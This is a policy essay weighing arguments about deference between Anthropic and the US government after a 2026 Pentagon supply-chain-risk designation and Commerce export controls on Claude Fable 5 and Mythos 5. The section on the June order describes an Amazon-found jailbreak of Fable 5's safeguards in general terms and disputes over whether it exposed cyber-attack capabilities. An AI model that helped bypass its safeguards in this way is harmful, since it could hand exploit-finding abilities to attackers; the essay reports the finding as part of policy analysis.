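# When an AI company calls for regulation: who should defer to whom

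## The question and the two disputes that raised it

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Some of these companies warn that their own technology could cause a catastrophe and ask governments to regulate it. In 2026 the US government acted twice against Anthropic, which had long done both, and the company objected each time. In March the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Such a designation is a finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems, and it bars the supplier from procurement. In June the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for all customers worldwide.

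The obvious retort to the objections, "you asked for this," conflates the question of whether a company that asked for regulation must defer to its regulator with the question of whether a regulator must defer to a company that has made strong safety commitments. To defer here means to accept another party's judgment in place of one's own, which is more than obeying. Anthropic obeyed the June order within five hours but did not defer to the government's judgment, and it published its reasons for thinking the order mistaken.

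Even if an AI company doesn't have to defer to an official, it doesn't follow that the official has to defer to the company. Suppose a restaurant owner has campaigned for years for health inspections, and one evening an inspector closes her kitchen because of a phone call, without looking inside. She can fairly contest the closure despite her campaign, since she campaigned for inspections and the inspector didn't do one. But that doesn't mean the next inspector should take her word that the kitchen is clean, however many hygiene pledges hang on her wall. Neither has to defer to the other, but someone does have to inspect the kitchen.

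The restaurant example favours the owner. In the June dispute, officials say that they did look, and the example cannot show whether they looked hard enough.

Discretionary government action is different from arbitrary government action, though people often use the two words interchangeably. Action is discretionary when it rests on an official's judgment in the particular case rather than on a rule set beforehand. It is arbitrary when it lacks adequate reasons or evidence, or treats like cases differently. An official with wide discretion may decide carefully and explain the decision well, while an official with a published rule acts arbitrarily if he applies it only to firms he dislikes. The usual remedy for both worries is a statutory process, in which legislation sets out who decides, on what evidence, by what standard and with what appeal.

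### What Anthropic had promised, and what it had asked for

A safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will test, restrict or withhold its models. Most are not legally binding. Anthropic's main commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. According to Anthropic's overview of its voluntary commitments, the policy's principle is that safeguards should be proportional to risk, so the company adds protections around a model's security and release when the model reaches certain capability thresholds.

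The company also writes the policy and can rewrite it, which a regulator has to take into account when considering whether to rely on it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists eight revisions between the first version and July 2026, and Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" in the introduction. Anthropic presented the largest recent change, in February 2026, as an update to match its current understanding of AI, while Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, called it a weakening of the company's safety pledge.

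Anthropic's requests for regulation grew. In September 2025 it endorsed SB 53, a California bill on large AI developers that became law later that month (Anthropic, 2025). The bill was mostly about disclosure. Developers would have to publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, release summaries of their risk assessments before deploying powerful new models, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The bill also protected whistleblowers, and it gave some legal force to previously voluntary promises by fining developers that broke the commitments in their own frameworks. None of the merits Anthropic listed amounted to a power to stop a release. The company praised the bill for relying on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, an earlier California bill. It also said that it would prefer federal rules to a patchwork of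 state ones, and that regulators should be able to update the rules as the technology moved.

Even this much drew criticism. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the company of regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm shapes rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) quotes Sacks as calling the method "fear-mongering".

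In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and declined to release it to the public. It first gave access to twelve American technology and financial firms, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the flaws. About 40 more American software companies got access later.

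By June, Anthropic was asking for much more than the duty to publish it had sought nine months earlier. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block models that fail it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block 'dangerous'* (2026) reported that he compared this with aviation, where the authorities ground unsafe aircraft. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the accompanying proposals, describes a path from transparency to government authority "to block or deter dangerous deployments". Amodei said the matter was urgent because the evidence of AI's power and risks had lately "become undeniable", with Mythos as the leading example, as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The Commerce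 Department acted two days after the essay.

### The Pentagon dispute

The earlier dispute was over the terms on which the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, and was unrelated to those proposals. The US District Court for the Northern District of California gives the best account of the sequence of events in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputes.

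American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for military customers was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the department did with the model. The limits seemed to trouble no one at first, and while they were in force the department gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

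In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and agree to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, traded emails and draft contract language. Amodei said Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake there could be grave. On surveillance, he also argued that AI makes possible things nobody foresaw when existing laws were written.

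One of these emails, from 15 January 2026, bears directly on who should defer to whom. Amodei wrote that Anthropic made its proposals "with tremendous respect and deference" for the department's expertise. He said they came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. So he was proposing a division of labour based on the department's knowledge of war and the company's knowledge of Claude. But judging whether Claude is fit for a given military use requires both kinds of knowledge. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had already ordered on 9 January that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" term.

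Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were an odd pair, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that the military cannot do without it.

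Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the department wanted. He had also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that the company's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

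Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, although many reports date the designation to that post, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The determination was narrower than the post. It kept Anthropic out of the department's own systems and contracts but left contractors free to use Claude on other work. The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), also dates the determination to 3 March and says it was prompted by the company's refusal to authorise the two uses by contract. Negotiations continued even after the signing, and on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

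Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The California court ruled for the company in August. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government on 25 September. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case before all its judges, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

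### The June order

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners.

Relations with the government were already strained, and not only by the Pentagon. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations, many of them foreign, that were to receive the earlier Mythos model. The company then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one recipient, a telecommunications firm, of ties to China. White House officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that they had threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks before the June order. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut the firm off without needing a threat. The two sides also disagree about the release of Fable 5. Anthropic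 says the government explicitly approved it, while officials say the company failed to honour an executive order of 2 June that had set up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release.

Amodei's essay appeared on the Wednesday. Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 and had found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Accounts differ on how this came about. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy mentioned the finding on a call arranged for another purpose. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the company was answering the administration's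 request for feedback. Herrera and Nolan also report that Jassy stressed to Bessent that the cyber capabilities of every frontier model worried him, including those from other companies.

Senior officials met on the morning of Friday 12 June, and in the afternoon Amodei joined three calls with a group that included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The officials wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and at some point set a deadline of 90 minutes. Amodei argued that the bypass unlocked one specific behaviour and did not defeat the safeguards as a whole. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". According to Sacks, as reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei refused to act and the administration then reluctantly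 issued the controls. The source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company never refused to resolve the issue. Each account favours the side that gave it, and no transcript has settled the matter.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a given export. No published rule had indicated that a model like Fable 5 would need one. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The decision was therefore highly discretionary. Whether it was also arbitrary depends on the reasons for it, which are hard to establish. According to a Reuters report in the Miami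 Herald, Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a source who attributed the order partly to suspicions that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic understood the issue to be the jailbreak, and complained that the letter gave no specifics.

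Lutnick's order required a licence to send the models abroad or to give any foreign national access to them, wherever that person was. It did not forbid Americans at home to use them, but they lost access too because of a doctrine of export law called the "deemed export". The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that handing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. On this reading, Anthropic would need a licence to give access to a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle, or to a foreign employee in its own offices. Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to know each user's nationality, and it said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check this in real time. The order took effect at once, and Lutnick had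 warned of civil and criminal penalties. By 10 p.m. both models were offline everywhere. This was almost certainly in line with what officials wanted, since they had pressed Anthropic by phone that afternoon to take the model down altogether.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that it would comply with the directive but disagreed with it, and that it still believed the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. It objected to how the government had acted, saying that it wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" and that the government had not followed one.

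The company's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks stalled the following Tuesday. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a lawsuit to overturn the order, filed on 23 June by an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, allowing Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under export controls. Axios's *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the second letter, in which he reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

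He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter against the technique in Amazon's report. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic kept negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its partners. In return, according to Sobhan (2026), *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic fell short, so keeping these safety promises was now a condition of selling the product.

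### Two different quarrels

After 12 June, as Axios observed in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), Anthropic was on a Pentagon blacklist as too dangerous for the government's own use and under a Commerce licensing regime as too dangerous for foreigners. These are separate disputes with different origins, and they test different claims.

The Pentagon dispute began over contract terms, with the government, as a customer, wanting fewer limits on the product than Anthropic would accept. The June order began over a safety judgment. The government was then acting as a regulator and wanted tighter safeguards than the company thought necessary. So Anthropic was the more cautious party in February and the less cautious one in June. A principle such as "defer to whoever is more worried" would have favoured the company in the first dispute and the Commerce Department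 in the second. "Defer to the government" would have gone against the company both times, but applying it to the Pentagon case requires a further reason why a seller should have to accept a buyer's terms.

The charge of inconsistency, that a developer which asked for regulation cannot fairly object when it is regulated, therefore fits the June dispute best. Anthropic had asked for a power to block dangerous models, and an official blocked two of its models. It had never asked for the military to write its usage policy. The Pentagon dispute mostly raises the reverse question of how much weight the government owed to a developer's view of what its own model was fit to do. The two issues are not completely separate, because one of the two contract limits also rested on a safety judgment, that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force on its own.

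Accounts differ on whether the first quarrel helped to cause the second. Sacks denies any connection, and a White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was "completely unrelated". Herrera and Nolan report that the fight deepened an existing animosity towards the company among the president's technology advisers and so created the conditions for the June dispute. That is plausible and, if true, would matter a great deal in judging whether the June order was arbitrary. But their evidence is about the mood among officials, and it does not show that Lutnick would have treated another company's jailbreak differently.

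## The case that a company which asked for regulation should accept it

People who say that Anthropic got what it asked for are making several arguments about two events. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the technology analyst Ben Thompson and the weapons maker Palmer Luckey wrote in March about the Pentagon. David Sacks and two bloggers, SE Gyges and M.G. Siegler, wrote in June about the export controls. A reply that answers one argument may not answer another, so it helps to consider them separately.

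### Admission: Anthropic had called the model dangerous

Sacks gave his account on X on Saturday 13 June, the day after the order. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein quotes parts of it (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable 5's guardrails, Sacks wrote, and the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Albergotti quotes the sting of the post, which is that Anthropic had always put safety first in its talk and had now "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". As premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

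1. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human.
2. Fable 5 is the same underlying model with safeguards around it.
3. So a hole in the safeguards gives that ability to anyone who finds the hole.
4. A company that puts safety first cannot leave such a hole open and go on selling the product.
5. So Anthropic should have fixed the hole or withdrawn Fable 5 when officials asked, and it cannot complain that they forced it to.

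Premises 1 and 2 are true. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its April announcement of Project Glasswing that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work, and that Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. "Cyber weapon" is a stronger phrase, but it is not far-fetched for such a tool.

The problem is premise 3. A company can consistently say that its model has dangerous abilities and that a particular weakness in its safeguards is minor, if the weakness doesn't give access to those abilities. Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities which other public models could find without any bypass. If so, the danger of Mythos is irrelevant, because nobody had reached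 Mythos. But officials said, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Only testing can show which account is right, not anything Anthropic wrote about Mythos in April.

Sacks would have a stronger argument if he claimed only that nobody could be sure that Friday afternoon whether the jailbreak gave access to the model's dangerous capabilities. When capabilities are dangerous enough, even a small chance that they are exposed justifies suspending the model for a few days, and Anthropic itself had told everyone how dangerous these were. The company had also said at the launch of Fable 5 that it did not expect any developer to be able to rule out jailbreaks. It repeated on 12 June that someone would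 probably find a universal jailbreak in time, meaning a method that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Having given both warnings, it could hardly be surprised that officials were alarmed by the first report of a jailbreak.

Anthropic objected that this standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" by frontier developers. But a reader who takes the company's own warnings fully seriously might reply that they call for a halt. To answer that reader, Anthropic has to claim that its safeguards reduce the risk of Fable 5 to roughly that of models already on sale. It did claim this, citing thousands of hours of attempts by its own staff, the US and British governments and private testers to break the safeguards. The claim may well be right, but it rests on test results, and a company that has advertised the danger must be ready to show those results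 when someone reports a hole in its safeguards. Sacks therefore has a good case that Anthropic, rather than officials, had the burden of proving how serious the hole was, though he has not caught the company in a contradiction.

A cruder and weaker version of the argument comes from a Washington technology policy expert, who told Fox Business that an administration will naturally be tough on a company that leads the conversation about safety and then seems reluctant to deal with a safety concern. This is believable as an account of how officials think, but as a justification it penalises candour. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports a Financial Times count of words in Anthropic's and OpenAI's public statements and their chief executives' writing. In 2026, five in every thousand of Anthropic's words concerned risk, regulation or restrictions,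 compared with 0.6 in every thousand of OpenAI's. If officials hold developers to their warnings and leave the quiet ones alone, Anthropic will carry the heavier burden whichever company has the riskier models, and every developer will learn to warn less.

### Request: Anthropic had asked for government control

Andreessen gave the shortest version of this argument. He wrote, in a post quoted in full in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026), that every person who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. The reasoning behind the jibe is that these people wanted the government to control AI and now it does, so they either have nothing to complain about or never meant what they said.

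Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, has spent years calling for more oversight of AI, so the charge was aimed at people like him. He replies that Andreessen has reduced a question with many parts to whether the government should have more control or less. A person can want public oversight of how companies train frontier models and still think it wrong for the Pentagon to punish a supplier that won't help with domestic mass surveillance. In Wiblin's example, you might support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety, then object when he closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers who want to get through. That isn't hypocritical, though it would look like changing sides if the only question were whether the chief should have more power or less.

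This reply is enough for the Pentagon dispute. But Wiblin was speaking on 25 March, and the case got harder in June, when the request and the result were close by almost any measure. His reply can be extended to cover June, since how officials decide is also part of the question. Extended far enough, however, it would excuse a company from accepting any order, because every real order will differ in some way from the one its advocates pictured. If each difference cancels the request, a company that asks for regulation has committed itself to nothing.

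Whether a condition is real or an excuse depends mostly on when the company stated it. In the essay of 10 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the power to rest on "third-party assessment" and to cover only four kinds of risk, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The order came two days later, so Anthropic did not invent these conditions to escape it. Whether the order met them is disputed. Gyges goes through the passage clause by clause and finds that it did, while Rozenshtein calls the order a "standardless export letter" and presumes that Amodei had something else in mind. That dispute is about what happened in June and no longer concerns Andreessen's scale.

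Wiblin also makes a concession that helps his opponents more than he lets on. Suppose, he says, you think that cities should decide on zoning, but your city's mayor is blocking all new housing, which you think is harmful. Wiblin says it isn't hypocritical to weigh your support for the process against your opposition to the outcome. That's right, but you have to favour the process at least some of the time, because if you support the city's decisions only when you like them, you are supporting your own housing policy rather than the city's right to decide.

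The same goes for Anthropic. Its 12 June statement complained that officials had misjudged the jailbreak and had not followed a proper process. Any company that loses under any process will say that officials misjudged the facts. Someone who asks for a blocking power has to expect some mistaken blocks and can't treat each one as a reason to reject the power. The complaint about process is different, because Anthropic had asked for a process and said what it should be like.

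### Foreseeable misuse: those who lobby for a power answer for how officials use it

Gyges doesn't defend the June order. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, calls it "probably at least somewhat" political or arbitrary, and has little faith that the present government can handle any radically new technology. The complaint is that Anthropic should have seen it coming:

1. For years Anthropic pressed for the government to have more power over AI.
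2. It was foreseeable that some officials would use such a power badly, and people told Anthropic so.
3. Anthropic went on pressing after the government changed hands, and even after the Pentagon had tried to ruin it.
4. Whoever lobbies for a power in the face of such warnings shares the blame when officials misuse it.
5. So Anthropic shares the blame for the June order.

Gyges also guesses that Anthropic expected the rules to fall mainly on others, such as small firms, university researchers and developers of open-source models. Siegler expresses the same suspicion in the title of *Regulation for Thee, Not for Me*. *Did Anthropic ask for this?* concludes that a developer who thinks no existing institution can govern the technology should work out how to build one that can, or stop making the technology, rather than leave the problem to an imaginary government that only does good things.

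Even if all of this is right, it doesn't follow that Anthropic should accept the order. Gyges's argument only works if the order was a misuse, and a misuse is something to oppose. If you lend your car to a friend you know is a drunk, you are partly to blame for the crash, but you don't have to defend his driving. If anything, you have a special duty to help get him off the road. The argument does support criticism of Anthropic's earlier conduct and some scepticism towards its next proposal.

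Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if Anthropic had kept silent about blocking powers, because he did not use a power that Anthropic had lobbied for. Rozenshtein traces the order to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, and notes that the Commerce Department had sent the same sort of letter before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The Harvard Law Review essay names the provisions that the department cited, one on military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia and China, and one on interim controls for emerging technology. These laws and regulations were all in force before Amodei published his essay, and Congress had enacted none of its proposals.

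That answer is good but incomplete. Anthropic had campaigned for export controls on chips, and the June essay calls for them to be "expanded, tightened, and coordinated" with other countries. So the company had helped make AI a subject of export law and present it as a contest with China. A commenter on philipreal's page at the forum LessWrong called the order the "natural end result" of that framing, and deserved to the extent that it hurt Anthropic. Gyges expects that, if anyone sued, a competent government lawyer would spend much of the time in court reading Amodei's warnings into the record. On this view, Anthropic gave officials reasons to use their power, though not the power itself.

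How much blame that deserves depends on whether the reasons were sound. A doctor who truthfully reports an outbreak isn't responsible when the mayor quarantines the wrong street. Officials and critics both seem to accept that Mythos can do what Anthropic said. If it can, the company was right to say so, because silence would have left hospitals and banks exposed. The chip campaign is more open to criticism, because Anthropic was arguing for a particular legal tool and not just reporting a fact. The Commerce Department can use that tool quickly and without public comment, as was clear from the chip cases.

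The rules Anthropic proposed would apply to Anthropic, so "rules for other people" is not a fair description of them. According to Anthropic's summary of its framework, they cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps used in training). The developer must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Those thresholds exclude the academics and small companies that Gyges took to be the targets. They would include a very large company that gives its models away, so Gyges may be partly right about open source. Regulatory capture also remains a worry, because a rule can bind the company that wrote it and still hurt its rivals more.

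Siegler's position is milder than his title. He thinks, from what he has read and heard, that Anthropic probably has a point about the jailbreak. His complaint is that the company acts as though having a point were enough, when it has to work with people and must often compromise to get its way. This may be good tactical advice, but even if a company is wrong to fight, it isn't obliged to agree. He also notes that the administration seemed in no hurry to regulate anybody else, so at that moment the regulation applied only to Anthropic, which is close to the reverse of his slogan.

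Gyges does raise one point that Anthropic needs to answer. Anyone who asks for a new state power ought to design it for officials they distrust. Anthropic says it has tried to do this. The summary refers to "concrete safeguards" against misuse of the blocking power, which Gyges overlooks when claiming that the company never proposed any protection beyond the ordinary courts. It is fair to ask whether those safeguards would hold against a determined official, and after the year Anthropic has had, it can't dismiss the question.

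### Power: no state will tolerate a private rival

Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his newsletter Stratechery, begins with the claim that international law is "fake" because nobody can enforce it against a strong state. He then asks what follows if we take literally Amodei's January remark that selling advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Nuclear weapons limit what other states can do to a country, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea. If AI is going to matter as much, he argues, then a company that controls the best AI and sets terms for the military is building a power that could rival the state, and no state will tolerate that. He concludes that Anthropic can either accept a subordinate position and leave the final say over how its models are used to Congress and the President, or expect the government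 to destroy it or remove Amodei.

Thompson qualifies this argument, though his critics sometimes overlook that. He says he doesn't want Anthropic destroyed, that today's models obviously don't rival the US military, and that Hegseth's threat to cut the company off from every contractor was extreme and seemed to go beyond the law. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, made a rougher version of the argument. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that if technology companies take away office jobs and refuse the military, the government will nationalise their technology.

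Wiblin grants that this may be a good forecast of how powerful actors behave, but objects that Thompson moves from what states do to what the rest of us should accept. Thompson does this explicitly when he writes that "might still makes right". If a gang collects protection money from a shopkeeper, a friend might sensibly tell her to pay, because everyone can predict what will happen if she refuses. But it would be strange for the friend to add that the gang is therefore entitled to the money. Similarly, Thompson may have shown that Anthropic was imprudent, but the question here is whether a company should accept the other side's judgment, and it can yield to superior force without doing so.

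Thompson's argument depends entirely on the remark about North Korea, not on Anthropic's having asked for regulation. A developer with equally strong models that had never spoken in favour of oversight would face the same choice.

Wiblin's second reply is about motive. If officials had become afraid of a private nuclear power, he says, they would have gone after the whole industry. They would have worried about designs leaking to China and about incompetent developers, taken a bill to Congress and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. In March they were doing none of this. They were punishing one company over contract terms while offering its competitors looser ones. Later events have weakened part of that reply. The executive order of 2 June dealt with new models in general, and Sobhan reports that by the end of the month officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.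 That looks more like a state that regards the technology itself as strategic. But these events don't show why Hegseth acted in February, and OpenAI received a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal order.

The weakest part of Thompson's case is probably the claim that there are only two options. Private companies in the United States own and run nuclear reactors under federal licences whose conditions are public, and the government has not needed to destroy them. A state can tolerate dangerous technology in private hands when the law sets the terms. Amodei's June essay asks for something similar. It compares present models to aircraft, accepts that later ones may be more like nuclear material and need stricter rules, and says that AI may soon be too capable to entrust entirely to governments or to companies. Thompson is uneasy about AI surveillance and wants new laws to deal with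 it. Both men therefore want the law to settle the matter eventually, but they disagree about who should decide until it does. Thompson's objection to Amodei deciding is that he is "not elected and not accountable to the public".

Thompson said his argument did not need a moral premise, but he adds one when he points out that the government is elected and Anthropic is not. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* takes this point from him. With it, Thompson's argument is no longer about power and becomes the same as Luckey's.

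### Democracy: elected leaders should decide how the military uses AI

Luckey founded Anduril, which sells weapons to the Pentagon. In a post that Thompson quotes at length, he asked: "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" He argues that in a democracy, voters must be able to remove the people who decide on the use of force. If a contract forbids certain uses, somebody has to interpret it. They must decide what counts as autonomous, and whether a weapon counts as defensive if it is protecting a ship in the middle of an attack, or if the fleet is sitting off the coast of a country that regards its presence as aggression. Whoever settles these questions is making military policy, so a supplier that insists on such terms is claiming a share of a power that belongs to elected leaders. Luckey told an interviewer that anyone who wants defence companies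 to go beyond the law in choosing their customers really wants a "corporatocracy", according to Fortune (2026).

This is the best of the five arguments when applied to the Pentagon dispute. Its point about interpretation is correct, even for terms that sound good to everyone. Wiblin concedes that it might be a reasonable ground for the government to end the contract and buy from someone easier to work with. In the New York Times interview *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*, one speaker says the administration was right that political leaders, not Amodei, should decide when autonomous lethal weapons are ready.

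In practice, Anthropic's share of power was small. It could neither monitor nor enforce its two limits, and Wiblin says the contract did not let it cut the military off suddenly, even if it strongly objected to a use. So in any dispute over what "autonomous" meant, the department would have kept using the model according to its own reading while the lawyers argued. If Luckey says the principle matters more than the practice, he needs to explain a remark he made to Axios in mid-March.

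Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) quotes Luckey as saying that somebody could probably have got "something equivalent to those policies" by raising the matter in the right way and not antagonizing people. In an earlier post, he had written that the United States "cannot possibly accept" such terms. If a more tactful negotiator could have obtained them, accepting them can't have put the republic at risk.

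The main reply to Luckey is that his premises don't justify the designation. Wiblin points out that letting elected leaders decide how the military fights doesn't mean that every citizen must supply whatever those leaders want, on terms the leaders alone set, and be ruined for declining. The department's right to refuse Anthropic's terms entitled it to take its business elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. That would have given Luckey everything he asks for, since no company would then stand between the chain of command and its weapons. The designation went further, and the speaker in the New York Times interview says that "the punishment is the real question". Justifying that punishment would take a separate argument, for example that Anthropic's products really did endanger government systems.

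Wiblin also cites a YouGov poll for the Economist in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to back companies that restrict military use of their AI as to say that the military should use it however it likes. This is weak evidence against Luckey's view, which is about elections and laws. He can tell those Americans to ask Congress for the restrictions they want.

Unlike a contract, a regulator's order such as the one in June is not something a company can decline. Luckey's premise therefore supports a duty to obey, and Anthropic did obey. Whether the premise supports more than that depends on which elected leaders, if any, had made a decision. Congress had never voted on a power to recall AI models. An appointed secretary had applied a general export statute. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to this kind of product. People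 who care most about democratic authority over AI have a reason to want Congress to pass a statute, and Anthropic had been asking for one.

### Inconsistency and error

Suppose the replies so far fail, and Anthropic really did contradict itself in June. At least one of its two positions must then be wrong, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Anthropic could restore consistency either by agreeing that the order was right or by deciding that it should never have asked for a blocking power. Critics who say "you asked for this" assume it must do the first, though some of them have no grounds to. Sacks had dismissed Anthropic's warnings as fear-mongering in October 2025. If he was right then, the warnings and the request were mistaken, and an order based on the same warnings looks doubtful as well.

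Sacks has a good defence for changing his mind, because Anthropic announced Mythos in between and that was new evidence. But the same defence applies to Anthropic, which can reasonably judge each model by what testers found in it.

Siegler thinks that Anthropic's complaint sounds hypocritical and that it is probably correct. These views are consistent, because whether a complaint is hypocritical is a separate question from whether it is correct. A smoker who warns you that smoking causes cancer is right, even if he is a hypocrite because he claims to follow his own advice.

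Hypocrisy can damage a person's standing to complain. But even if Anthropic had lost its standing altogether, many other people affected by the order had not. Its customers had lost a tool they were paying for, and its foreign employees had lost access to what they were working on. None of them had written an essay asking for government control of AI. Whether the order was justified towards them depends on the danger, regardless of what Amodei had said on 10 June or any hypocrisy on Anthropic's part.

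Still, inconsistency matters when we have to take someone's word. On 12 June officials had to decide how far to trust Anthropic's assurance that the jailbreak was narrow. A company's assurances deserve less trust if it loosens its standards whenever they become expensive. In February, Anthropic's position put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk, and perhaps much of its other business, and people who risk that much money for a position usually believe it. In June its position was the profitable one. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and according to Fox Business the company had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. There is therefore more reason to discount what Anthropic said about the jailbreak than what it said about surveillance.

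On the other hand, people who argue in bad faith tend to state their principles only when they need them, whereas Anthropic had published its conditions before the order and its view of jailbreaks at the launch. Such people also tend to want exemptions for themselves, but Anthropic wrote on 30 June that the government should put its rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers. That is easy to write, and we would learn more from how Anthropic responded if an official blocked a competitor's model on equally disputed evidence. Anthropic would then have to choose between defending the competitor and benefiting from the model's absence from the market.

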